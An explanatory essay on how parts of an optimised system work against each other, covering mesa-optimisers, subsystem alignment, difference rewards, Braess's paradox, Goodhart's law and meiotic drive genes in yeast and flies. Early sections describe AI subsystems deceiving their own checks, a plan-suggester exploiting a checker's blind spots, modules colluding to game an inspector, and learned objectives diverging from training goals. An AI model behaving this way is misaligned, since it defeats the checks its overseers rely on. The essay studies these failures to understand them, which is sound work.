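# When the parts of one optimised system work against each other: arms races, sabotage and negotiation among components

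## How parts of one system come to have goals of their own

Suppose a program that designs houses has a separate module for staircases, and its designers train that module on a score that measures only how easy the staircases are to climb, how solid they are and how good they look. Training will then favour any change that improves the staircase, including one that takes floor space from the bedrooms or puts the stairwell where the kitchen should go. As a result, a program meant to design good houses contains a part that designs good staircases even when they make the house worse.

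Many optimised systems have this structure. Natural selection acts on individual genes as well as on the animal that carries them. Some machine-learning methods train two neural networks on opposing objectives. Firms pay their employees individually. Biologists, computer scientists and economists have all studied what happens when parts can be rewarded without improving the performance of the whole. Each field has its own vocabulary, but a few terms are enough to describe all three.

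### Terms

A *component* is a part of a system that selection, training or tuning can change so that it responds to reward. The staircase module is a component, unlike a brick. The *global objective* measures the success of the whole system, here the quality of the finished house. A *local objective* is the quantity used to select or train one component, here the staircase score. A *proxy* is a measure used in place of what the designer wants because it is easier to observe or optimise. For example, the number of steps of legal height is a proxy for a staircase that people can climb safely. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much of a success or failure each component is responsible for. If buyers reject a house because of its roof but the training process attributes the failure to the stairs, it changes the wrong module.

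*Sabotage* is behaviour, intentional or not, that lowers another component's output and raises the reward of the component doing it. A staircase module that earns points for outscoring the kitchen module can gain by ruining the kitchen. A reward that depends on doing better than others, rather than on doing well, is a *relative reward*. In an *arms race*, each component's improvement puts pressure on its rival to improve in response, as when the staircase module learns to claim floor space early in the design and the kitchen module then learns to claim it even earlier. *Collusion* is coordination that raises the components' rewards without serving the global objective. For example, a module that draws plans and a module that checks them can both earn full marks by settling on plans too simple to contain an error.

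*Negotiation* is any process by which components with different objectives arrive at a joint action, including the use of prices or bargaining rules. For example, the modules might bid for floor space out of fixed budgets. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no component can raise its own reward by changing its behaviour alone. Two modules that both claim space as early as possible may be in equilibrium even though this makes the house worse, because a module that waited would lose space to the other.

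Staircase quality is the module's *goal* only in the sense that training favoured whatever raised the staircase score. A gene has a goal in this limited sense too. The module has no wishes about the score and need not represent it anywhere.

### Subgoals, pointers and search

The example of the house and its stairs comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what makes it hard to describe an agent that is physically part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is made of parts, so its adversaries may be inside it as well as outside. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of keeping these parts from working at cross purposes *subsystem alignment*. They give three fairly obvious reasons why anyone would build an agent with parts that fight each other: subgoals, pointers and search.

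Subgoals arise because dividing a task may be the only efficient way to solve it. This causes problems when a part pursues only its own piece of the task. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with a large aim, such as saving the world, that gives a sub-agent the sole goal of making money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look like ordinary ways of making money but would destroy the world to make more money.

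The natural remedy is to have the staircase module judge each staircase by its effect on the house. But a module that could do this fully would be a second house-designing program inside the first, and dividing the labour would save no work. The module therefore needs a smaller objective that points to the main one. This pointer is usually a proxy, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimises it. The reward then goes to a module that appears to the rest of the system to be doing its job, even if it isn't doing what the designer wants.

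Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with two parts. The objective of its epistemic subsystem is to have accurate beliefs. Its instrumental subsystem acts on the world and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing, so it can raise its score either by improving the world or by making the beliefs too favourable. If the instrumental subsystem is much more capable than the epistemic one, deceiving it may be easier than improving the world. Similarly, a staircase module whose inspector works from photographs can pass by producing stairs that photograph well.

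Demski and Garrabrant think that conflict may not be very hard to prevent among parts that people design in full, or in subgoals that a system sets explicitly. But designers eventually reach a point where no one knows how to divide the problem further. They then have to use trial and error, searching a large space of candidate solutions and keeping those that score well. If the space is rich enough, it contains candidates that are themselves optimising something.

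### When search finds another searcher

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named such a candidate a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". The *base optimiser* is the training procedure, which searches through possible networks for one that does well on the base objective. The network it finds is a mesa-optimiser if it also searches, for example through possible plans, for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues would say that the cap has a purpose but no goal, using "goal" in a stricter sense than the one above.

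Why would training favour a network that searches? Their argument rests on a small model. Let P be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of different situations the network will meet, each of which needs its own policy. Let x be the bits of search that the network performs for itself when it meets a situation, and f(x) the bits that training must spend to find a network capable of that. What remains of the training effort has to be spread over all N situations, so the optimisation that reaches each one is

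(P − f(x)) / N + x.

A network that does no searching gets P/N, so searching is better when x exceeds f(x)/N, or equivalently when N is larger than f(x)/x. If it takes 400 bits of training to find a network that can do 20 bits of search, finding one is better than tuning fixed habits when there are more than 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they list pressures against search. Penalties on running time disfavour networks that search, and training that proceeds by small improvements may never reach one, because half a search algorithm can be useless. They offered no trained example in 2019 because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day.

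The danger is that the inner objective (the *mesa-objective*) may match the base objective only on the cases covered in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may competently head for the red objects. They also draw an analogy with evolution, in which selection for reproductive success produced human brains, yet people sometimes decide not to have children. They do not expect this analogy to survive close scrutiny.

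Hubinger and colleagues warn against reading "mesa-optimiser" as "subagent". The term refers to a whole network that implements a search, not to a small agent that has emerged inside the network. Having a mesa-optimiser is therefore a different problem from conflict between components, though a system of several trained components can have both. For example, if one module designs the staircase for a house, the score used to train it may be a poor guide to the quality of the house. Correcting that score would not solve the other problem, which is that the module found by training may be searching for something other than a high score.

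### Parts of unequal strength

The outcome in the two-part agent depended on which part was stronger. Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, turned this observation into a test for designs. A design is robust to scaling up if it keeps working as the system becomes more capable, and robust to scaling down if it at least fails gracefully when the system is less capable than planned. It is *robust to relative scale* if it does not rely on the parts being similarly strong.

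His example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws. While the two are evenly matched, the plans that get through are mostly sound. If only the suggester gets stronger, it finds plans that exploit the checker's blind spots, and approval is no longer good evidence of quality. This happens even though neither part's objective has been changed. Demski and Garrabrant note that generative adversarial networks, a pair of networks trained as opponents, can fail in a related way when one gets too strong.

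Readers of Garrabrant's post disputed how much this matters in practice. One argued that designers can often measure the relative strength of the parts, and can rely on mild assumptions, such as that one more training update does not make a model much better. The reply was that this assumption is too weak for asymmetric games, where a single model may improve faster at one side than at the other. The objector agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting cases. Suggesting and checking is such a game, so the assumption offers little assurance about the designs that worry Garrabrant most.

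### Whether the parts are agents

Describing the parts of a system as fooling and exploiting each other treats them as small agents. Demski and Garrabrant call their own two-part example "not particularly realistic" because it gives each subsystem a separate identity and goals of its own. They keep the example because subsystems that work at cross purposes are still hard to avoid, and harder to deal with when nobody built them deliberately.

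Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thinks agents made of other agents are common and deserve a theory. His *Hierarchical Agency* counts something as an agent when the useful way to predict it is to attribute beliefs and desires to it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is a far shorter description than any account of the cat's muscles. A firm and its employees all count as agents by this criterion, but in a shopping-centre crowd probably only the individual people do. This replaces the question of whether a component is "really" an agent with the practical question of how useful it is to describe it as one. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what turns a collection into an agent.

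In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit argues that we lack mathematics for the relation between a system and its parts. Game theory, he says, handles agents on one level, such as two firms, but has no good way to express a firm that wants its employees to be more loyal. For example, members of a cult give up much of their agency to the group, but their preferences come to agree with the group's, so a model based on conflicting preferences would miss the problem. In cancer, the opposite happens and a part breaks away from the whole. In a well-functioning family, the members gain from belonging. One commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* doubted that a single formalism is the right aim, since economics and psychology use mathematics for pieces of their systems and combine many tools to understand the whole.

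Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply a piece of the missing mathematics. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a high probability doubles as a strong preference. To combine agents they take a weighted geometric mean of the distributions and rescale it to sum to one, so that the whole is the same kind of object as its parts. Agent i, with distribution Pᵢ, gains from joining a whole with distribution P if

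E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ],

that is, if the outcomes of the whole score better on average, by the agent's own log-probabilities, than the outcomes it would have produced alone.

When there are only two possible outcomes, two agents with different probabilities can never both gain from pooling them. The pooled probability of outcome A lies between the agents' own probabilities. Pooling therefore raises the lower probability, which benefits that agent only if it put A above one half, and lowers the higher one, which benefits the other agent only if it put A below one half. Both conditions cannot hold, because the agent that must be below one half has the higher probability.

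A third outcome makes compromise possible. Suppose two modules each put 0.7 on house plan A. One puts 0.299 on B and 0.001 on C, and the other reverses those two figures. Pooling with equal weights gives A about 0.95, and each module's expected log score rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents cannot all gain under any weights, and that an agent can gain from joining a group while a subagent inside it loses. They do not claim that anyone could identify these subagents as pieces of a trained network. Their results on who gains also treat each agent's distribution as fixed, so they address whether a whole could suit all its parts but not what the parts will do once training starts to change them.

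Whether the parts harm the whole depends on their rewards. A local objective can differ from the global one without doing damage. Training the staircase module on staircases will keep improving the house as long as every change that raises the module's score also makes the house better. A component can do harm without being an agent in Kulveit's sense if it changes in response to its rewards.

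## When improving each part improves the whole

Suppose the staircase and kitchen modules each start with an output of 20 points and have 10 units of effort to spend. Each unit spent on work adds 1 point to the module's own output, and each unit spent on sabotage takes 2 points from its rival's. The global objective is the house's total output, which is highest when both modules spend all their effort on work. Each then reaches 30 points, for a total of 60.

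Now let training reward each module with

own output − λ × rival's output,

where λ sets how much the comparison with the rival matters. At λ = 0 the rival's output makes no difference, and at λ = 1 the reward is simply the module's lead. A unit of work raises the reward by 1 and a unit of sabotage raises it by 2λ, so sabotage pays better once λ exceeds 1/2. Both modules then spend all ten units on sabotage, and total output falls from 60 to 0 with neither of them ahead.

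The table gives a module's reward at λ = 0.8, depending on how it and its rival spend their effort.

| | Rival works | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Module works | 6 | −6 |
| Module sabotages | 12 | 0 |

Sabotage gives a module a higher reward in both columns, but both modules would get more if both worked than if both sabotaged. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At λ = 1, each module gets 0 whether both work or both sabotage, so a designer who watched only the rewards could not tell that the house had got worse.

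The threshold of 1/2 is the amount a unit of work adds divided by the amount a unit of sabotage destroys. A unit of work usually adds less as a module improves. If another unit of work on the kitchen would add only 0.2 points, sabotage earns more reward than work once λ exceeds 0.1. A reward that was harmless early in training can therefore become harmful later without changing.

### Selection among many rivals

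A reward can be relative without anyone choosing a value for λ. In replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, a type becomes more common when its payoff exceeds the population average, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains. Suppose N modules compete in this way, and module i has output yᵢ. Its advantage over the average is

yᵢ − (average of all N) = ((N − 1)/N) × (yᵢ − average of the other N − 1).

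The factor in front scales the value of work and sabotage equally, so it doesn't affect which one selection favours. The rest of the expression is the module's own output minus 1/(N − 1) times the output of each rival. Selection on relative success therefore acts like setting λ = 1/(N − 1).

With two modules, λ is 1, and a module gains more from sabotage than from work. With three, λ is 1/2, and a unit of sabotage gains it exactly as much as a unit of work. With 101, λ is 0.01, so taking 2 points from one rival gains it only 0.02, and each of the 99 uninvolved modules gains the same amount.

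This protection disappears if a single act harms every rival. Corrupting a floor plan that the other 100 modules rely on might take 2 points from each, which lowers their average by 2 and helps the saboteur twice as much as working would. N counts only the modules being compared, so if a training procedure tests a thousand modules in pairs and keeps the better of each pair, N is 2. The formula does not cover contests with a single prize, such as some promotions in firms, where harming the closest rival may matter most.

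### Aligned rewards

A designer who can choose the rewards doesn't have to settle for a small λ. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) asked what each router in a data network should optimise so that the whole network carries traffic efficiently. They call aligned rewards *factored*. Let z describe what all the components do, G(z) be the global objective, and gᵢ(z) be the reward of component i. The rewards are factored if, whenever component i alone changes its behaviour, gᵢ rises if and only if G rises.

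Wolpert and Tumer point out that making the rewards add up to G does not ensure that improving each part improves the whole. For example, suppose the two modules can also spend effort on taking floor space, and each unit of that effort adds 1.5 points to the taker's output and subtracts 2 from the rival's. If each module's reward is its own output, the two rewards sum to the total, but taking space earns a module 1.5 per unit of effort, against 1 for work. Both modules therefore spend all their effort on taking space and finish with 15 points each, so the house scores 30 instead of 60.

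The *difference reward* avoids this by comparing the system with what it would have been without the component:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z without i).

Dᵢ is aligned with G because its second term leaves out component i, so nothing i does can alter that term. Any change in i's behaviour therefore changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G. Wolpert and Tumer call Dᵢ the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

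Without the staircase module, the kitchen module would have its initial 20 points plus whatever it added by working. The staircase module's difference reward is therefore its own output minus the damage it does to the kitchen. A unit of work still adds 1, but a unit of sabotage now subtracts 2 and a unit spent taking floor space subtracts 0.5, so both modules get the highest reward by working.

Giving every component G itself as its reward is also aligned, and it's simpler, but each component then struggles to learn which of its actions helped. Suppose there are 100 modules whose outputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. If one module improves by a point, the other 99 hide the improvement, because their total varies by about 10. Subtracting the output the system would have without that module removes this noise. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments in *Optimal Payoff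 Functions for Members of Collectives*, rewards of this type did substantially better than a shared reward. The signal can only be made so clear, because, as *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes, rewards cannot in general be fully aligned and also depend only on the component's own behaviour.

The difference reward requires an estimate of how the system would have scored without the component, and simply removing the component may give a useless one. A house with no staircase might score 0, in which case the staircase module's difference reward would equal G and all the noise would come back. The designer can instead compare the house with the same house fitted with a standard staircase. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* supports this substitution, stating that a reward stays aligned when the designer subtracts any quantity that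 doesn't depend on the component's own move.

Effects that unfold over time are harder to handle. If the kitchen module responds tomorrow to what the staircase module does today, the comparison has to leave out that response as well. Wolpert and Tumer's theorem covers this case, but their routing program only approximated it. In particular, it ignored how one router's choices affected what the others learned. That may be tolerable in a network with steady traffic, but it is a serious omission where components keep adapting to each other.

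### One objective for everyone

In a *potential game*, whenever any component changes its behaviour alone, its reward changes by the same amount as a single function that is the same for all components. G is that function when every component receives G as its reward, and also under difference rewards. If components adjust one at a time and make only changes that raise their own rewards, each change also raises G, so the system never returns to an earlier state. With finitely many options, it must eventually stop at an equilibrium, which rules out an endless arms race.

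Changes that would each improve the whole if made alone can make it worse if made together. Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers that can each send a packet by a private link, at a cost of 2, or by a shared link that costs x³ when x packets use it. With both packets on private links, the total cost is 4. Moving one to the shared link reduces it to 3, but moving both raises it to 8. Even routers with the same objective could make this mistake if they chose simultaneously.

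The equilibrium can also be poor. Suppose a house scores 100 if both modules work in metres, 60 if both work in feet, and 20 if they differ. Two modules that both use feet are stuck, because either one would lower the score by switching alone. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* argues that an aligned system cannot suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which users who each pursue their own interest ruin a shared resource. This is true in that no component gains by lowering G, but the components may still miss the best available state. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues tried to improve what the components learn by combining difference rewards with reward shaping, which adds hints without changing which states are equilibria.

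Components free-ride when effort causes them a private loss that the shared objective leaves out. Suppose ten components split G equally, and each unit of work adds 1 to G but takes 0.3 from the component that does it. That component's share of the gain is only 0.1, so it does nothing. If all ten did one unit of work, each would gain 1 and lose 0.3. Even without private losses, an idle component can learn to stay idle under a shared reward, because it receives credit whenever the others do well. Some learning programs have used auctions to assign credit more accurately.

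A reward can also be partly shared. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of systems built from several language models, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) write an agent's reward as α times its private payoff plus (1 − α) times a team payoff. In the house example, suppose the private payoff is a module's lead over its rival and the team payoff is total output. A unit of work then adds 1 to the module's reward whatever α is, and a unit of sabotage adds 4α − 2. Sabotage adds more than work only when α exceeds 3/4, so basing slightly more than a quarter of the reward on the team payoff is enough to prevent it.

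Hao and colleagues also define an agent's *deviation gain*, the most it could add to its reward by changing its behaviour alone. This measures how stable a state is, not how good it is. In the table above, the deviation gain is 6 when both modules work and 0 when both sabotage. A designer who only minimised deviation gains could end up with the worst outcome, so the survey also requires an improvement in the collective objective. It also covers a formal result from 2025 in which Liang and colleagues show that suitably tuned rewards can make universal cooperation an equilibrium when agents contribute to a public good in turn.

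### A new road that slows everyone down

Components can harm the whole even when they have no way to damage each other. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey take longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End, and can go through either A or B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45. On the other route, the road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100. The drivers split evenly, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

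Now someone builds a road from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to use it needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. Once everyone drives from Start to A to B to End, both congested roads carry all 4,000 drivers and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to an old route would take 85 minutes, so nobody switches back. The journey now takes every driver 15 minutes longer than it did before the road was built, even though each has chosen the fastest route available.

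The new road can reduce total travel time, which is lowest when 500 drivers use it and 1,750 take each of the old routes. The average trip then takes about 64.7 minutes. But the 500 would need only 45 minutes while the others needed 67.5, so drivers who chose for themselves would crowd onto the new road.

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total that any assignment of routes could achieve. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 when the delay on each road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus a time proportional to traffic.

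A 1920 example from the economist Arthur Pigou reaches that bound. One of two roads always takes a minute, and the other takes x/1,000 minutes when x of the 1,000 drivers use it. All the drivers take the second road, since it is never slower, and they spend 1,000 minutes in total. An even split would take only 750 minutes in total. The bound fails if delay rises more steeply. If the second road's delay is the tenth power of the fraction of drivers using it, the price of anarchy is about 3.5.

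Braess's network is a potential game, so drivers who switch to faster routes one at a time eventually stop switching. Each switch lowers a function that gives congestion delay only about half the weight it has in total travel time. On a road where T drivers each face a delay of T/100, total travel time is T²/100, while this function is about T²/200.

Difference rewards make each driver account for the delay they cause others, which is half of the travel time they add. One more driver on a road that already carries T drivers spends about T/100 minutes on it and delays each of the others by 1/100 of a minute, which adds another T/100 minutes in total. A toll equal to that second amount would make drivers take both into account. With the best assignment, each congested road carries 2,250 drivers, so using it takes 22.5 minutes plus a toll worth another 22.5. All three routes then total 90 minutes,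 including tolls, and no driver gains by switching.

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated networks of five to eighteen routers. In one of them, under heavy traffic, adding a link raised the average cost per packet from 72.00 to 87.37 when each router chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets. When routers learned from an approximate difference reward, the same link raised the cost only from 72.25 to 73.41. These figures overstate how well the learning method worked, because about half of its routing decisions came from a calculation that used complete information about the network's traffic. Without that calculation, the method did about as well as lowest-cost routing in this network and worse in a larger one. The results support the choice of reward more than the claim that routers could easily learn from it.

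Learning can cause a similar failure. In the El Farol bar problem, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* also describes, people decide each night whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. If most of them predict a quiet night, they go and crowd the bar, and if most predict a crowd, they stay home and leave it empty. Any prediction they share is therefore wrong, however well each person learns from past attendance.

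### When the objective is only a measure

The calculations so far assume that G is what the designer really wants. In practice it is usually a proxy, so even perfectly aligned components may push the system in the wrong direction. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors in the proxy's favour.
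- *Extremal*: very high scores lie outside the range in which the proxy and the goal went together.
- *Causal*: intervening on the proxy, or on what links it to the goal, breaks the connection, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the designer's choice of proxy.

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law needs an adversary. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. They think this variant is probably the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can correct for the expected error. For example, if goal and error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, a candidate 10 points above average on the proxy should be about 5 above average on the goal. This is compatible with Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the effect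 is unavoidable, because the correction improves the forecast but leaves the same candidate at the top of the list.

The harm from a proxy's error depends on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, optimising the proxy produces only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the top proxy scores come mainly from extreme errors, and among those scores, higher ones go with worse results. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

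*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will do worse than one that ignores the proxy, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. Another result, known there as Goldilocks' law, is that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the present level of performance even when only a few bits of information about the true objective are available.

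These three analyses of proxies concern a single optimiser. A second optimiser can exploit the way the first one selects. Suppose an inspector scores staircases by quality plus the brightness of their photographs, and a supplier wants to sell varnish. The supplier can offer the inspector a set of designs in which the varnished staircases have the bright photographs. The inspector will then tend to choose varnished staircases, even if varnish and brightness were unrelated before. Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this form to represent Campbell's law, people's tendency to corrupt an indicator once decisions depend on it.

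*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the analysis to several optimisers and lists five failure modes. Three involve an opponent, who may exploit a victim's objective, feed the victim false or filtered data, or take control of the system the victim runs on. The other two, *coordination failure* and *accidental steering*, need no opponent. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals waste resources competing for something they could have shared. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

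Accidental steering limits what a designer can conclude from Goldilocks' law. Restricting each component's capability doesn't necessarily restrict what the components do together. Suppose a proxy stops tracking the goal once the system moves more than 10 units from its starting point, and each of four components can move it 3 units. Each component would pass a safety test on its own, but together they can move the system 12 units.

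## Genes that kill rival genes in the same genome

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each copy normally reaches half of the *gametes*, the eggs, sperm or spores that begin the next generation. This equal split aligns a copy's local objective, the number of offspring that inherit it, with the global objective, the organism's total number of offspring. In an organism with ten offspring, a copy reaches five on average, and that average can rise only if the organism has more offspring.

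A *meiotic driver* is a gene, or a group of genes inherited together, that reaches more than half of the gametes. The name comes from meiosis, the cell division that produces gametes. Some drivers bias the division itself. In maize, a variant of chromosome 10 called Ab10 carries genes for motor proteins that pull it towards the place where the egg will form, so plants with one copy pass it to about 70% to 83% of their offspring. Other drivers destroy the gametes that lack them. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, review cases from plants, fungi, insects and mammals. They expect many more to be found, since a driver is easy to miss if it is weak, suppressed, or already present in every member of the population.

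### A poison and its antidote

The fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* normally lives as single cells with one copy of each gene. When food runs out, two cells can fuse and go through meiosis, which produces four spores. Many of the yeast's drivers belong to a family called *wtf*, and each works alone.

A *wtf* driver encodes two proteins in overlapping stretches of DNA. The shorter one is a poison that gets into all four spores. The longer one, an antidote, has nearly the same sequence plus about 45 extra amino acids. Only the spores that inherit the gene have enough antidote to survive. *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers* (Nidamangala Srinivasa, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the antidote clumps together with the poison and takes it to the vacuole, the compartment where the cell breaks down waste. The poison stays active in spores without the gene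 and kills them.

When a cell with the driver mates with a cell without it, two of the four spores carry the driver. If the killing is complete, the other two die, which halves the parents' fertility. The driver still ends up with two copies, as it would under fair inheritance, so its advantage is entirely relative. Its share of the living spores rises from 50% to 100%.

Measurements come close to this count. López Hernández, Helston and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, report that *wtf* drivers destroy about half the spores of a mixed mating and are inherited by more than 90% of the survivors. Bravo Núñez, Sabbarini and colleagues (2020), in *Dramatically diverse Schizosaccharomyces pombe wtf meiotic drivers all display high gamete-killing efficiency*, tested 22 more *wtf* genes and found eight new drivers, all of which kill efficiently.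 The damage nearly disappears when both parents carry the same driver, because every spore then inherits the antidote. *Atypical meiosis can be adaptive in outcrossed Schizosaccharomyces pombe* notes that the drivers are therefore largely invisible in the inbred strains that geneticists usually study.

### Why a rare driver gains little

Let p be the share of cells that carry the driver, and t the fraction of vulnerable spores that it kills. If cells mate at random, a fraction tp(1 − p) of all spores dies, and the driver's share in the next generation is

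p′ = p / (1 − tp(1 − p)).

In the one-driver case of the equations in López Hernández, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), *Modeling the evolution of Schizosaccharomyces pombe populations with multiple killer meiotic drivers*, a driver with complete killing that starts at a frequency of 50% reaches 67% in one generation. One that starts at 1% reaches only 1.01% in the same time. It takes more than 90 generations to reach 10%, then only ten more to pass 50%.

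The driver spreads slowly at first because killing spores that lack it doesn't create extra copies of it. It benefits only by having fewer competitors, and while 99% of cells lack the driver, nearly all of that benefit goes to those cells.

Even slight harm to the cell can therefore stop a rare driver from spreading. If carrying the gene reduces a cell's success by a fraction s, the driver spreads only once its frequency p exceeds s/t. With complete killing and a 2% reduction in success, a rare driver declines unless something else raises it above 2% of the population. Chance can do this in a small population. The yeast's life cycle can too, because a few founding cells may multiply without sex for many generations. If one of two founders has the driver, it may already be at 50% when mating begins.

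A driver that kills sperm can spread much more easily when it is rare. A male animal makes far more sperm than will ever fertilise an egg, so the surviving sperm can replace the dead ones and he may have as many offspring as before. A driver gains most from killing rivals when its own relatives replace them. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) uses equations that fit this case. If the driver does no other harm, its share grows from p to p + tp(1 − p) in one generation, where t is 1 for a fully effective driver, so such a driver at 1% almost doubles its share.

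Inbreeding also slows a driver's spread, because a driver kills only when a carrier mates with a non-carrier. López Hernández, Helston and colleagues labelled yeast cells with two fluorescent colours and counted which cells mated. In the common laboratory strain, cells of different colours mated only 43% as often as they would have at random, though some wild strains came much closer to random mating. In their models and laboratory populations, this amount of inbreeding slowed the spread of a *wtf* driver without stopping it, provided the driver did not reduce its carriers' fitness in other ways.

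### When drivers kill each other's carriers

No strong *wtf* driver has reached every *S. pombe* cell, although by this reasoning each eventually should. Individual strains carry between 4 and 14 apparently working drivers, and the sets differ from strain to strain.

An antidote usually works only against the poison of its own gene or a very similar one. If a mating cell has two distinct drivers that its partner lacks, and they are on different chromosomes, a spore must inherit both to survive, and only one in four does. Each additional driver of this type halves the fraction that survives, so four would leave one spore in sixteen.

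In 2024, López Hernández and colleagues modelled populations with two such drivers and found that both usually spread to every cell. However, both die out if they are on different chromosomes, they kill every vulnerable spore, and the population begins with fewer than a third of its cells carrying both drivers and the rest carrying neither. A rare carrier nearly always mates with a cell that has neither driver, and only the one spore in four that inherits both drivers survives. Each driver leaves one copy where fair inheritance would have left two, because the other driver kills the spore containing its second copy.

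Two distinct drivers can also occupy the same position on the chromosome, so no spore inherits both. The stronger one usually wins unless it starts too rare. If one kills 90% of vulnerable spores and the other 60%, the first needs a starting share above 40% to win. The model assumes an infinitely large, randomly mating population. López Hernández and colleagues expect chance losses in real populations to make it much less likely that both drivers spread.

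The rivalry favours new poisons. Once every cell has a driver, a duplicate of it gains no advantage, because the original's antidote protects against both. If the duplicate changes enough that the old antidote no longer works against its poison, it can spread again. Edvalson and Larracuente (2025), in *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species*, point out that selection can therefore favour drivers that diverge from each other even when no other gene suppresses them.

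A new poison helps the gene only if its antidote changes to match. The two proteins share most of their sequence, so one mutation can alter both, but the new antidote does not always neutralise the new poison. Nidamangala Srinivasa and colleagues engineered *wtf* variants with this mismatch. Such a gene kills the spores that carry it, and the researchers suggest that genes like this may be a hidden cause of infertility in wild yeast.

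Recombination, in which two genes exchange segments, may produce new poison-antidote pairs faster. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, joined parts of two *wtf* genes in four ways and tested the hybrids in baker's yeast. One hybrid made a poison that was neutralised by its own antidote but not by the antidote of either parent gene. They saw no drive when they put this hybrid into fission yeast, so they have shown that recombination can produce a new poison and antidote, but not yet that it can produce a new driver.

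They also deleted each of the 25 *wtf* genes of a laboratory strain, one at a time, and every resulting strain grew normally. Their growth test could detect only large differences, but it provided no evidence that the genes help a cell that is not mating.

A successful driver should eventually decay, since its poison has no victims once every cell has the antidote. Mutations can then disable the poison and later the antidote. Yet the *wtf* family is about 100 million years old. Xu, Suo and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Modes of wtf Meiotic Driver Genes in Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, compared nearly 1,000 *wtf* genes from wild strains and found several dead copies that had regained their function. In each case, a related gene elsewhere in the genome had overwritten the damaged sequence. This kind of repair helps explain how the family outlives its individual drivers.

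### Suppressors in the rest of the genome

A gene elsewhere in the genome usually gains nothing when a driver kills half the spores, because its own copies in those spores are lost too. A mutation that stops the killing can therefore spread. In fission yeast, some *wtf* genes have lost the poison and make only the antidote. Each strain has between 8 and 17 of these antidote-only genes, and some protect spores against closely related drivers.

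The best-studied arms race between a driver and its suppressor is in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. A male fly passes his X chromosome to his daughters and his Y to his sons. *Dox*, a gene on the X, prevents sperm with a Y from developing properly, so more than 80% of the offspring are daughters. This puts genes on the other chromosomes at a disadvantage, because when females become common, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter.

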